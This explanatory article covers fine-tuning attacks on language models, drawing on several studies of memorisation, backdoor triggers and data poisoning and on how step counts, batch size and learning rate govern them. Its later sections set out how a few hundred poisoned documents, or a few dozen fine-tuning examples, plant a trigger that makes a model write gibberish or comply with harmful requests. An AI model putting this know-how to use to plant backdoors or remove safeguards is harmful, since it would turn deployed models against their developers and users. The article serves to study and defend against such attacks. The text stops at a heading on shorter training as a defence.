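# Fine-tuning attacks that insert unwanted data into a model, and how their effect depends on training length

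## What a fine-tuning step does and who decides how many there are

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to adapt a general language model to one job, such as customer support. It can also train a model to do things its developer never wanted: reproduce a text word for word, behave a certain way when given a secret trigger, comply with dangerous requests, or supply technical knowledge that the developer had tried to keep out. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker either fine-tunes a model for such a purpose or plants examples in somebody else's fine-tuning data.

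An attack's effect depends heavily on how long the training lasts. Several research groups have built safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning, and they typically test these against an attack of one fixed length. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, object that an attacker with a copy of the model can train for longer. Papers give the length in steps, epochs, examples or tokens, and converting between these units requires knowing settings that a phrase like "resists 500 steps" omits.

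### One step of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its weights, and models in this field commonly have seven or eight billion of them. During training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. Researchers measure loss in units called nats and average it over many tokens.

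The gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A step takes a small group of examples, the batch, computes the loss and the gradient on it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, *L<sub>B</sub>* for the loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step moves the weights. In practice most people fine-tune with a refinement of this rule, Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight separately. With Adam, every step moves a trained number by roughly the learning rate, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by an AI company, explains. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset,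 so 80 examples in batches of eight make ten steps an epoch, and over three epochs each example takes part in three steps.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves them fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the original model has a weight matrix *W*, the fine-tuned one uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

with only *A* and *B* open to change. The rank *r* sets their size, and α is a constant. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the total. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged until training begins.

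On small datasets, LoRA performs almost as well as full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the two methods on nine models and four commercial datasets. Full fine-tuning reached a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Thinking Machines found no difference on small and medium datasets, but a growing one once the data exceeded what LoRA's added matrices could hold. The resulting weights do differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and that LoRA makes a model forget less of what it knew before.

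Later steps usually reduce the loss less than early ones. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Those runs passed through their data only once, so the result may not apply to attacks on small datasets, which repeat the data many times.

### What an attack can insert, and how researchers measure it

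Memorisation is usually measured by the extraction rate, the share of a set of training texts that the model continues word for word when given their opening words. This rate can rise sharply while the loss falls only slightly. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 and samples from its predicted probabilities, it reproduces the whole passage about once in 200 tries (0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.005). At 0.99 per token, it does so in about 60% of tries, although the loss is only about 0.1 nats per token lower.

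A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. It is measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. Careful testers also run prompts without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves on every prompt does not have a backdoor.

General compliance with harmful requests is harder to count, since an answer can be evasive, wrong or useless without being a refusal. Researchers therefore have a second model grade the answers. Zloczower and colleagues use a judge from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 5. The grades are converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the answer's score is the average of these values weighted by the probabilities. For example, a judge evenly split between grades 3 and 5 returns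 0.75. A model's harmfulness is its mean score over 1,000 test requests, so a value of 0.5 can come from 1,000 half-useful answers or from 500 fully useful ones and 500 refusals. StrongREJECT scores from different papers are not necessarily on the same scale. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used StrongREJECT for one experiment with a different grading model and rewritten grading questions.

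WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, can test whether a model has gained new knowledge. It consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, on facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is a serious defect in a test of knowledge. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868, and made a second version of 1,076 questions in which the options are never shown side by side. One of their own models, trained on unfiltered data, scored 53% on the full test, 43% on the reduced one and 36% on the version without side-by-side options. A report that an attack raised a score from 25% to 40% therefore needs to state which version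 of the test was used. Even then, the score measures recall of facts, not the ability to put them into practice.

### Three attackers

A person who has downloaded a model's weights controls everything about the fine-tuning, including the data, the objective, the learning rate and the number of steps. The developer acts once, before release, and Zloczower and colleagues stress that the attacker then chooses the length of the attack in response. Computing time does little to limit attackers at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack in this section, on a model of 6.9 billion weights, in about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors.

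A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a file of examples but never holds the model's weights. The provider trains the model on its own machines and can inspect the data, refuse the job or test the result. The customer's control over training length varies by provider. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create fine-tuning job*, a customer may set the number of epochs, the batch size and a learning rate multiplier, or leave them all on automatic. The customer also chooses the size of the file, and a bigger file means more steps at a given batch size and number of epochs.

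Ordinary customers have reasons to stop training early. In *Fine-tuning best practices*, OpenAI advises using one or two fewer epochs if the model's answers become less varied than expected, and O'Neill and colleagues found that loss on unseen examples began to worsen after about two epochs. Neither problem would matter to an attacker who wants the model to recite a text word for word.

OpenAI is closing this route in stages. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it shut out existing customers that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. On 6 January 2027, it will end new self-serve jobs for the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

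The contributor of poisoned data has the least control. This attacker plants examples in a dataset that someone else will use, perhaps through a public collection or a contractor's work, and doesn't control how long the training lasts or what else the dataset contains. In this case, the total number of steps is a poor measure of how much training the planted examples get. Suppose that 90 of 9,000 examples are poisoned, the batch size is eight and the victim trains for three epochs. The run has 3,375 steps, but the chance that a random batch contains at least one poisoned example is 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or 7.7%, so only about 260 steps include one. In nearly all of those steps, the other seven examples in the batch are ordinary and also affect how the weights change.

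### Converting steps, examples and tokens

The number of steps follows from three other numbers:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences by fine-tuning on 9,000 examples for three epochs at a batch size of eight. This takes 27,000 ÷ 8 = 3,375 steps, and the first epoch ends at step 1,125. Their graphics processors handled four examples at a time and combined two such groups for each update, so a reader who took the batch size to be four would expect twice as many steps.

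Other papers report training length in tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that had never seen certain biology texts by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of such material, with 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens in each step. A full step holds 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens, so 305 million tokens would fill about 9,300 steps. The paper reports 10,000 steps, which matches its 80,000 examples, two epochs and batch size of 16. An average sequence length of about 1,900 tokens would explain the difference, though rounding could account for part of it.

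The biology attack ran for about three times as many steps as the attack on the six defences, but used at least 22 times as many tokens. Zloczower and colleagues cut their examples off at 512 tokens, so 27,000 of them come to at most 13.8 million tokens, compared with 305 million in the biology attack. Not all of the 13.8 million counted towards the loss, which covered only the harmful answers and not the requests before them.

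Two attacks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether their length is measured in steps or in examples. O'Brien and colleagues collected the settings of eleven studies of such attacks, including their own, and warned that the configurations are difficult to compare. In their list, Łucki and colleagues (2024) trained for at most 3,000 steps with a batch size of one, which amounts to 3,000 examples, counting repeats. Muhamed and colleagues (2025) stopped at 398 steps but used up to 32 examples in each, for a total of up to about 12,700. The first attack was more than seven times as long in steps, but the second was up to about four times as long in examples.

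Counting examples instead of steps is not enough, because batch size affects the outcome even when the data is the same. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch, which takes 625 steps at a batch size of eight and 78 at a batch size of 64, and the smaller batches reached a lower loss. But the effect was modest. Neither batch size nor learning rate explained more than 7% of the variation in final loss across their runs, while the choice of dataset explained more than half.

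Researchers also disagree on how to adjust the learning rate when the batch grows. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that the best rate for LoRA rises in proportion to batch size. O'Neill and colleagues saw it rise by about 17% with each doubling of the batch size in the smaller models of one family, and not at all in the other family. Studies of LoRA variants report conflicting gains on the same benchmarks, and *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) argues that comparing the variants reliably requires choosing the batch size carefully.

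The same learning rate has different effects under different fine-tuning methods. O'Neill and colleagues put the best rate near 0.001 for LoRA and near 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of about 33, while Thinking Machines found a ratio of 10. Loss changes little around the best rate, so the exact ratio is uncertain. By O'Neill and colleagues' figures, a rate of 0.0001 is a tenth of the best rate for LoRA but about three times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so 1,000 steps at that rate are gentle for LoRA but aggressive for full fine-tuning.

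Most runs also change the learning rate during training. A common schedule raises it from zero during a warm-up and then lowers it along a cosine curve. In the attack by Zloczower and colleagues, the warm-up lasted 337 steps and began at exactly zero, so step 1 changed nothing. The rates over the first 104 steps add up to about 16 steps at the peak rate, so a measurement taken at step 104 of that run can't be used to predict the result of a run planned for 104 steps. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

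Above a certain learning rate, more steps do harm. O'Neill and colleagues compared a cosine schedule with a constant rate on one model with eight billion weights. At a low rate of 0.0001, the constant schedule did slightly better, by 0.0175 nats on average, because the cosine schedule makes even smaller updates for much of the run. At 0.003, the constant runs finished between 1.7 and 5.0 nats worse than their own best point.

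## Text memorised word for word as fine-tuning goes on

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that much memorisation happens while the model is still improving on text it has not seen. People usually stop fine-tuning when the loss on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, stops falling, which is too late to prevent this earlier memorisation.

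### Memorisation before the best validation loss

Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned eight open-weight models from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights. They used eleven public datasets, including film reviews, news articles with summaries, biomedical abstracts and general instructions with answers. Each run used at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, so the longest run would take 5,000 steps at a batch size of eight. They trained on the data both with the task instructions (instruction tuning) and without them (domain adaptation).

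After every epoch, the researchers prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 consecutive tokens from a training example. They counted the example as memorised only if the next 20 tokens the model generated all matched the original. The model used greedy decoding, always outputting the most probable token, so the result did not depend on random sampling.

The number of newly memorised examples rose steeply in the first few epochs. In both the smallest and the largest Pythia model, much of this rise came before the epoch with the best validation perplexity (which is also the one with the lowest average validation loss) and before the epoch with the best task score. With no countermeasure, Pythia 2.8B memorised 12.2% of its examples, Pythia 12B 21.8% and Llama 3 70B 25.7%. The Pythia models all had the same pretraining data, so size is the likely reason for the difference between them. The percentages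 may include a few stock phrases that the models could already complete before fine-tuning, since the datasets are public and the definition of memorisation doesn't exclude them.

Among phrases sampled from all the datasets, the models memorised medical text, questions and named entities most often, and financial text, news and reviews least often. Slack and Al Moubayed suggest that this is because medical records and lists of questions follow templates, so they repeat the same word patterns many times.

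### Why recall appears suddenly

A toy calculation shows how a model can learn single tokens gradually and yet start reciting a whole passage quite abruptly. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the experiments. Suppose that the model gives the correct next token the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *z* is a single adjustable number. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is −(1 − *p*), so a training step with learning rate η adds η(1 − *p*) to *z*. The steps get smaller as *p* approaches 1. If we treat them as continuous motion, the number of steps needed to get from *z*<sub>0</sub> to *z* is

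$$t = \frac{(z + e^{z}) - (z_0 + e^{z_0})}{\eta}$$

The table starts from *p* = 0.01 and uses η = 0.5. Its last column gives the chance that a model sampling from its predicted probabilities reproduces a passage of 50 such tokens.

| Steps | Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of the whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.61 | practically zero |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.69 | about 10<sup>−15</sup> |
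| 32 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 216 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 60% |

The rows for 0.90 and 0.99 are the two cases worked out earlier, with times added. By step 32 the loss has fallen about 98% of the way, so someone watching only the loss would see an almost flat line over the next 184 steps, while the model becomes able to recite the passage.

Late in training, 1 − *p* is close to 1/(η*t*), so the chance of reciting a passage of *L* tokens is roughly *e*<sup>−*L*/(η*t*)</sup>. For the same chance of recall, a passage twice as long needs about twice as many steps, and doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps.

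Memorised text appears earlier in training with greedy decoding than with sampling. Once a token's probability passes 0.5, no other token can outrank it, so greedy decoding picks it every time. In the toy example, the passage would go from never appearing to always appearing at around step 11, long before sampling would reveal it. Real passages mix easy and hard tokens, and a single hard token can prevent an exact match until the model has learned it. A token that starts at a probability of 0.3 reaches 0.5 in about three steps, while one that starts at 0.0001 needs about 20.

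Each step in this calculation is a training step on the passage itself. In Slack and Al Moubayed's runs, each example was used in only one step per epoch, and the models still memorised many of them within eight epochs. Real models also share their weights across all tokens and examples, so a step on one text changes the predictions for others. The toy example can explain the shape of the curve, but its step counts don't apply to real training.

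### Stopping early and what it costs

If a model learns the easy parts of a passage first, partial copying should appear before complete copying. Slack and Al Moubayed tested this with an n-gram score, which is the share of all four-, five- and six-token runs in the correct continuation that appeared anywhere in the model's output. Examples that the model would memorise in the next epoch mostly scored well above those it never memorised, and the gap was wider in larger models.

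This gave them a stopping rule, which was to end training once the average n-gram score on the fine-tuning data exceeds 20 out of 100. Across the six models in their main comparison, the rule cut the memorised share from an average of 18.4% to 8.3%. It also made the models worse at their tasks, with scores 7.4% to 8.7% below the best reached without the rule, depending on the model. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where they call the loss of performance minimal.

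When Slack and Al Moubayed used an ordinary stopping criterion and chose the epoch with the best validation perplexity, memorisation was substantially higher, especially after instruction tuning. Choosing the epoch with the best task score reduced memorisation but gave worse perplexity.

Changing the loss worked better than stopping early. One method adds a penalty whenever the fine-tuned model gives an n-gram a much higher probability than the original model did. It reduced memorisation to 5.5%, with a performance gap of 5.0%, but the original model has to run alongside the training for comparison. The paper describes this as roughly a 40% reduction in memorisation relative to the stopping rule, but its own averages give 34%. An existing method called Goldfish loss did nearly as well, with 6.1% memorisation and a 5.2% performance gap. It leaves random tokens out of the loss, so the model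 gets no direct training on them, and each one can interrupt a word-for-word recitation.

An attacker who has the weights can ignore these measures. Someone who has planted a text in another person's dataset may succeed even if the victim stops training at the best validation loss, since the model can already recite the text by then.

### Planted secrets and repeated texts

Natural text is an awkward test of memorisation because a model can often guess how a sentence will continue. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) by adding artificial secrets, known as canaries, to the training data. A canary might be a random number inside a fixed phrase. They then measured its exposure, which compares the planted secret with every other secret of the same form:

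$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted one})$$

There are a million six-digit numbers. If the model assigns the planted number a higher probability than any other, its rank is 1 and the exposure is about 20, so an attacker can extract it reliably. If the number ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 10. Carlini and colleagues also recommended training several models, each with a different number of copies of the same canary, and plotting exposure against that number. They applied the method to Google's Smart Compose, a text-completion system trained on billions of sequences.

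In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) used canaries to measure memorisation during fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 (124 million weights) for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and emails. They also used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given text was in the training data, in this case from how much more probable the text was under the fine-tuned model than under the original. In a phase they called "memorization only", validation perplexity hardly changed but the attack kept getting more accurate. Tänzer and colleagues had seen a similar plateau in another kind of model and suggested that it didn't matter where on the plateau training stopped, but Mireshghallah and colleagues concluded that anyone with private data should stop early. Slack and Al Moubayed's results support that advice with much larger models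 and a stricter test, since membership inference can succeed even on a model that never reproduces its training text.

The canary was surprisingly hard to learn. Mireshghallah and colleagues planted 50 copies of a six-digit secret, but after full fine-tuning they reported exposures of only 1.3 to 7.0, well short of 20. GPT-2 may have learned the digits much less readily than Slack and Al Moubayed's larger models learned ordinary sentences because it is small and random digits can't be predicted from context.

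How often the model sees a text can matter even when the number of steps stays the same. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes for ten epochs on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release. They varied how many times each paper appeared while keeping the total number of examples fixed. With 1,000 examples, for instance, a duplication level of 20 means 50 different texts with 20 copies of each. Over ten epochs, the model then sees each text 200 times, compared with ten times without duplicates, in the same number of steps. They generated 1,000 texts from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. After full fine-tuning at the highest duplication level, the detector classed more than half the texts as paraphrases of training data.

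With LoRA, the detector found almost nothing at any model size or duplication level. Wang and Li conclude that LoRA greatly reduces the risk of extraction. But they used a learning rate of 0.0002 for every method. By O'Neill and colleagues' figures, which come from larger models, this is a fifth of the best rate for LoRA and nearly seven times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The LoRA models may have memorised less partly because their training was weaker. The task scores don't show whether this was so. On a set of medical conversations, word overlap with the reference answers was 0.208 before fine-tuning, 0.214 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 0.213 after LoRA, so neither method changed it much. Wang and Li also trained for ten epochs at a single learning rate, so their results don't show what LoRA would memorise if an attacker raised the rate or trained for longer.

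The two studies report different results for training only the head, the last part of the model, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that this leaked the most. On Wikipedia text, their membership attack identified 82% of the training examples after head-only training and 19% after full fine-tuning, at similar perplexity. Wang and Li detected no copying, but they also trained the last two layers below the head, and their test required the model to produce training text unprompted, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested adapters, which are small modules added to the model. The smaller adapters leaked less than full fine-tuning, but the larger ones had the highest canary exposure of any method on two of the three datasets.

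Training length can change which method memorises more. When Slack and Al Moubayed trained only the top layers of Llama 3 8B, unfreezing more layers reduced partial copying in the first few epochs but increased it in later ones. A comparison after two epochs could therefore rank methods differently from one after eight.

### How dataset size changes the timing

A theory developed for image generators predicts when copying should begin. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was, on average, less than a third as far from the nearest training picture as from the second nearest.

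In their main experiments, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many pictures the training set contained. Copies began to appear later, at about 300 steps for each picture in the set:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000 \qquad\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n$$

Here *n* is the number of training pictures. With 1,000 pictures, copying begins at around 300,000 steps, and with 10,000, at around 3 million. Training that stops after the images reach their best quality but before copying begins yields good images without copies. The two formulas give the same number of steps at about 330 pictures. With fewer pictures, by these rounded figures, copying would begin before the images reached their best quality.

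The number of times each picture is repeated does not by itself determine when copying starts. It could explain the results with batches of 512 pictures, because after 300*n* steps the model has processed each picture about 154,000 times, whatever the value of *n* (provided that it is at least 512). Bonnaire and colleagues tested this explanation with experiments in which every step used the entire training set. After a given number of steps, each picture had then been processed equally often in a large set and a small one, but copying still began later in the larger set, in proportion to its size.

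Bonnaire and colleagues' explanation concerns the function the network has to learn to remove noise. Part of this function is smooth and would be much the same for any large sample of faces. The rest is jagged and specific to the training pictures. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues derived this for a simplified two-layer network in which only the second layer learns. Each error in that network takes a time proportional to 1/λ to disappear, where λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix and describes how strongly the training data pull the weights in a particular direction. The eigenvalues fall into two groups. The large ones don't depend on *n* and correspond to learning what faces have in common. The small ones correspond to memorising, and when the network has far more weights than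 examples, the time they require grows in proportion to *n*. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, copying never begins, even with unlimited training.

Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, found that training images also became easier to identify as fine-tuning went on. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, normally on 100 images. To test whether an image had been in the training set, they generated new images from its caption and compared them with the original. A close resemblance suggested that it had. They repeated the test every 100 epochs from epoch 100 to epoch 500. By epoch 500, the attack on a set of celebrity faces gave a training image a higher score than an unseen one about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With 16 images in each update, 500 epochs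 on 100 images is about 3,100 steps.

Pang and Wang's membership inference became less accurate when they enlarged the training set from 100 images to 1,000, as expected from the theory. But membership inference doesn't show when the model began to reproduce whole images. They also took their first measurement at epoch 100, far later than the few epochs in which language models memorise text.

If the theory applies to fine-tuning language models, a small dataset leaves few training steps between learning and copying, and a step count that is safe for 100,000 examples could be far too high for 1,000. No experiment described here confirms this for language models. Bonnaire and colleagues trained image models of 1 to 16 million weights, mostly with plain gradient descent. With Adam, the theory's two times both came after far fewer steps, so the figure of 300 steps per example does not hold generally.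 Fine-tuning also starts with a model that already writes well, so the first of the two times has no obvious counterpart.

In the face experiments, the loss on held-out pictures began to rise some time before copies appeared, so stopping when that loss was lowest would have prevented copying. Slack and Al Moubayed found that much of the memorisation in language models happened before the held-out loss reached its minimum. Part of the difference may come from the tests, because continuing a passage for 20 tokens after a prompt from the original is much easier than producing a whole training image from noise.

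### New facts are learned late

Inserting a fact differs from inserting a passage because the model has to learn to answer a question correctly, not just continue a text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with a Google model, PaLM 2-S, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers to each prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

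The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions was best after five to ten epochs, when it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It took up to 50 epochs to learn them all. In the toy calculation, a token with a tiny initial probability also needs more steps than one that starts out fairly likely. This may partly explain why new facts were learned after the best validation score, while much of the ordinary text was memorised before it.

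Learning the new facts made the model worse at recalling old ones. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of this harm. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts from a mixed dataset barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, however, the models trained without those facts were clearly more accurate, despite having fewer examples.

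Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a linear equation fitted to measurements from every epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that make up half the dataset would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but for a model that has learned only unknown facts it predicts 28.6%, somewhat higher than the measured 25.8%. In this equation, the number of epochs affects accuracy only through what the model has learned by then, so extra training on facts it already knows should do little damage. Consistent with that prediction, when the training data contained only facts that the original model sometimes got right, accuracy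 fell from 43.6% at the early stopping point to 43.2% at epoch 50.

Researchers are still working out why new facts do this damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant, so a model may give them to the wrong questions. The paper notes that most earlier experiments mixed known and unknown facts in training, and it separates them by type of knowledge and task. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) continues this work and includes a mathematical "forgetting law". Gekhman and colleagues' experiment used isolated facts about people and places, but a model whose developer filtered a whole technical subject out of the pretraining data has far more to learn.

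## Poisoned examples and how many steps they take to work

A model can learn a backdoor from a few dozen or a few hundred poisoned examples that it sees only once each, whereas it usually needs several passes over a text to recall it word for word. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their percentage of the dataset. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text.

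### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) recommended for making the best use of computing power. The two smaller sizes also had separate runs with half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

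The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

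The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, particularly with 500 documents.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean data they received. The runs with half and double the data partly rule this out, because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. Writing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in a particular context, would need more examples.

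### Planted examples in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refused harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The training data consisted of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a compliant answer. Every dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples. Each run lasted one epoch, with a batch size of 32 and a constant learning rate of 0.00005.

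Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests containing a similar but incorrect trigger.

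Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these runs, in which *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The equation predicts that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact numbers are unreliable. The equation can't give a success rate above 86%, but the model just described reached 96%. A similar equation for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90.

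Those runs used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. The batch size was one, so each poisoned example took up one step. The model therefore needed 50 to 90 poisoned steps to reach 80% success, whether the run lasted 1,000 or 100,000 steps.

The attack needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates. In datasets of 1,000 examples, it needed 90 at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. The toy calculation for memorised text would have predicted a 16-fold reduction, but the number fell only 4.5-fold. Multiplying the number of poisoned steps by the learning rate is therefore not a reliable way to compare attacks. Attacks on Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

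### Counting the steps that contain poison

There is a plausible reason why clean data does so little to dilute the attack. If the trigger is a rare phrase, clean examples don't contain it, so they give the model little reason to change its response to it. Shuffling also spreads the poisoned examples thinly. With batch size *B*, the expected number of steps that include at least one of them is

$$\text{poisoned steps} \approx \frac{n}{B}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{B}\right]$$

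When *kB* is much smaller than *n*, this is close to *k*, so nearly every poisoned example falls in a different step. The table shows the result for a batch size of 32 and one epoch.

| Dataset size | Steps in the run | Poisoned steps with 20 poisoned examples | Poisoned steps with 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 15 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 313 | 19 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 20 | 98 |

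The Llama backdoor began to work at around 20 poisoned examples, and with that many, the number of poisoned steps hardly changes with the size of the dataset. With 100 examples, it changes much more, but the attack already succeeds most of the time. The shuffled runs therefore can't show whether the backdoor requires a certain number of poisoned examples or of poisoned steps.

Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model has to take a number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. Their evidence comes from resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point, with batches of 1,024 sequences. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. At a given density of poisoned sequences within a batch, the total number of poisoned examples needed was the same however often the poisoned batches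 came. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned and the batch size is 32. If the poisoned examples are shuffled among the rest, about 149 of the 313 steps include at least one. If they are packed 16 to a batch, only 13 steps do. Under the hypothesis, the backdoor should be weaker in the packed run, even though the model trains on the same 200 examples. A likely reason is that the gradients of all 16 examples in a batch are computed from the same weights, so they push the weights in much the same direction. With Adam, having many examples agree also hardly makes a step larger.

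The number of poisoned steps can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models needed slightly fewer steps when the batches were more densely poisoned. When Souly and colleagues used fully poisoned batches, four steps were enough, but those steps contained 4,096 poisoned sequences. They also saw the disadvantage of dense packing only in batches with about 100 or more poisoned examples, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

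Llama runs with all the poison at the start or end of fine-tuning give mixed support to the hypothesis. Because the researchers kept the refusals together with the poisoned examples, 20 poisoned examples took up only about two steps and 100 took up about seven. At the end of training, 100 were enough for a successful attack and 20 were not, which fits the hypothesis. But 20 at the start left a backdoor, even though they also took up only about two steps and a long stretch of clean training followed.

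Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this difference. They suggest that clean fine-tuning somehow changes the weights so that the backdoor is harder to learn. Consistent with this, when the poisoned examples came at the end, fewer were needed in a dataset of 1,000 examples than in one of 10,000. Shuffling them throughout the dataset generally worked best. When the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, poisoned examples at the end became ineffective, while shuffled ones worked about as well as before.

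### Shorter training as a defence

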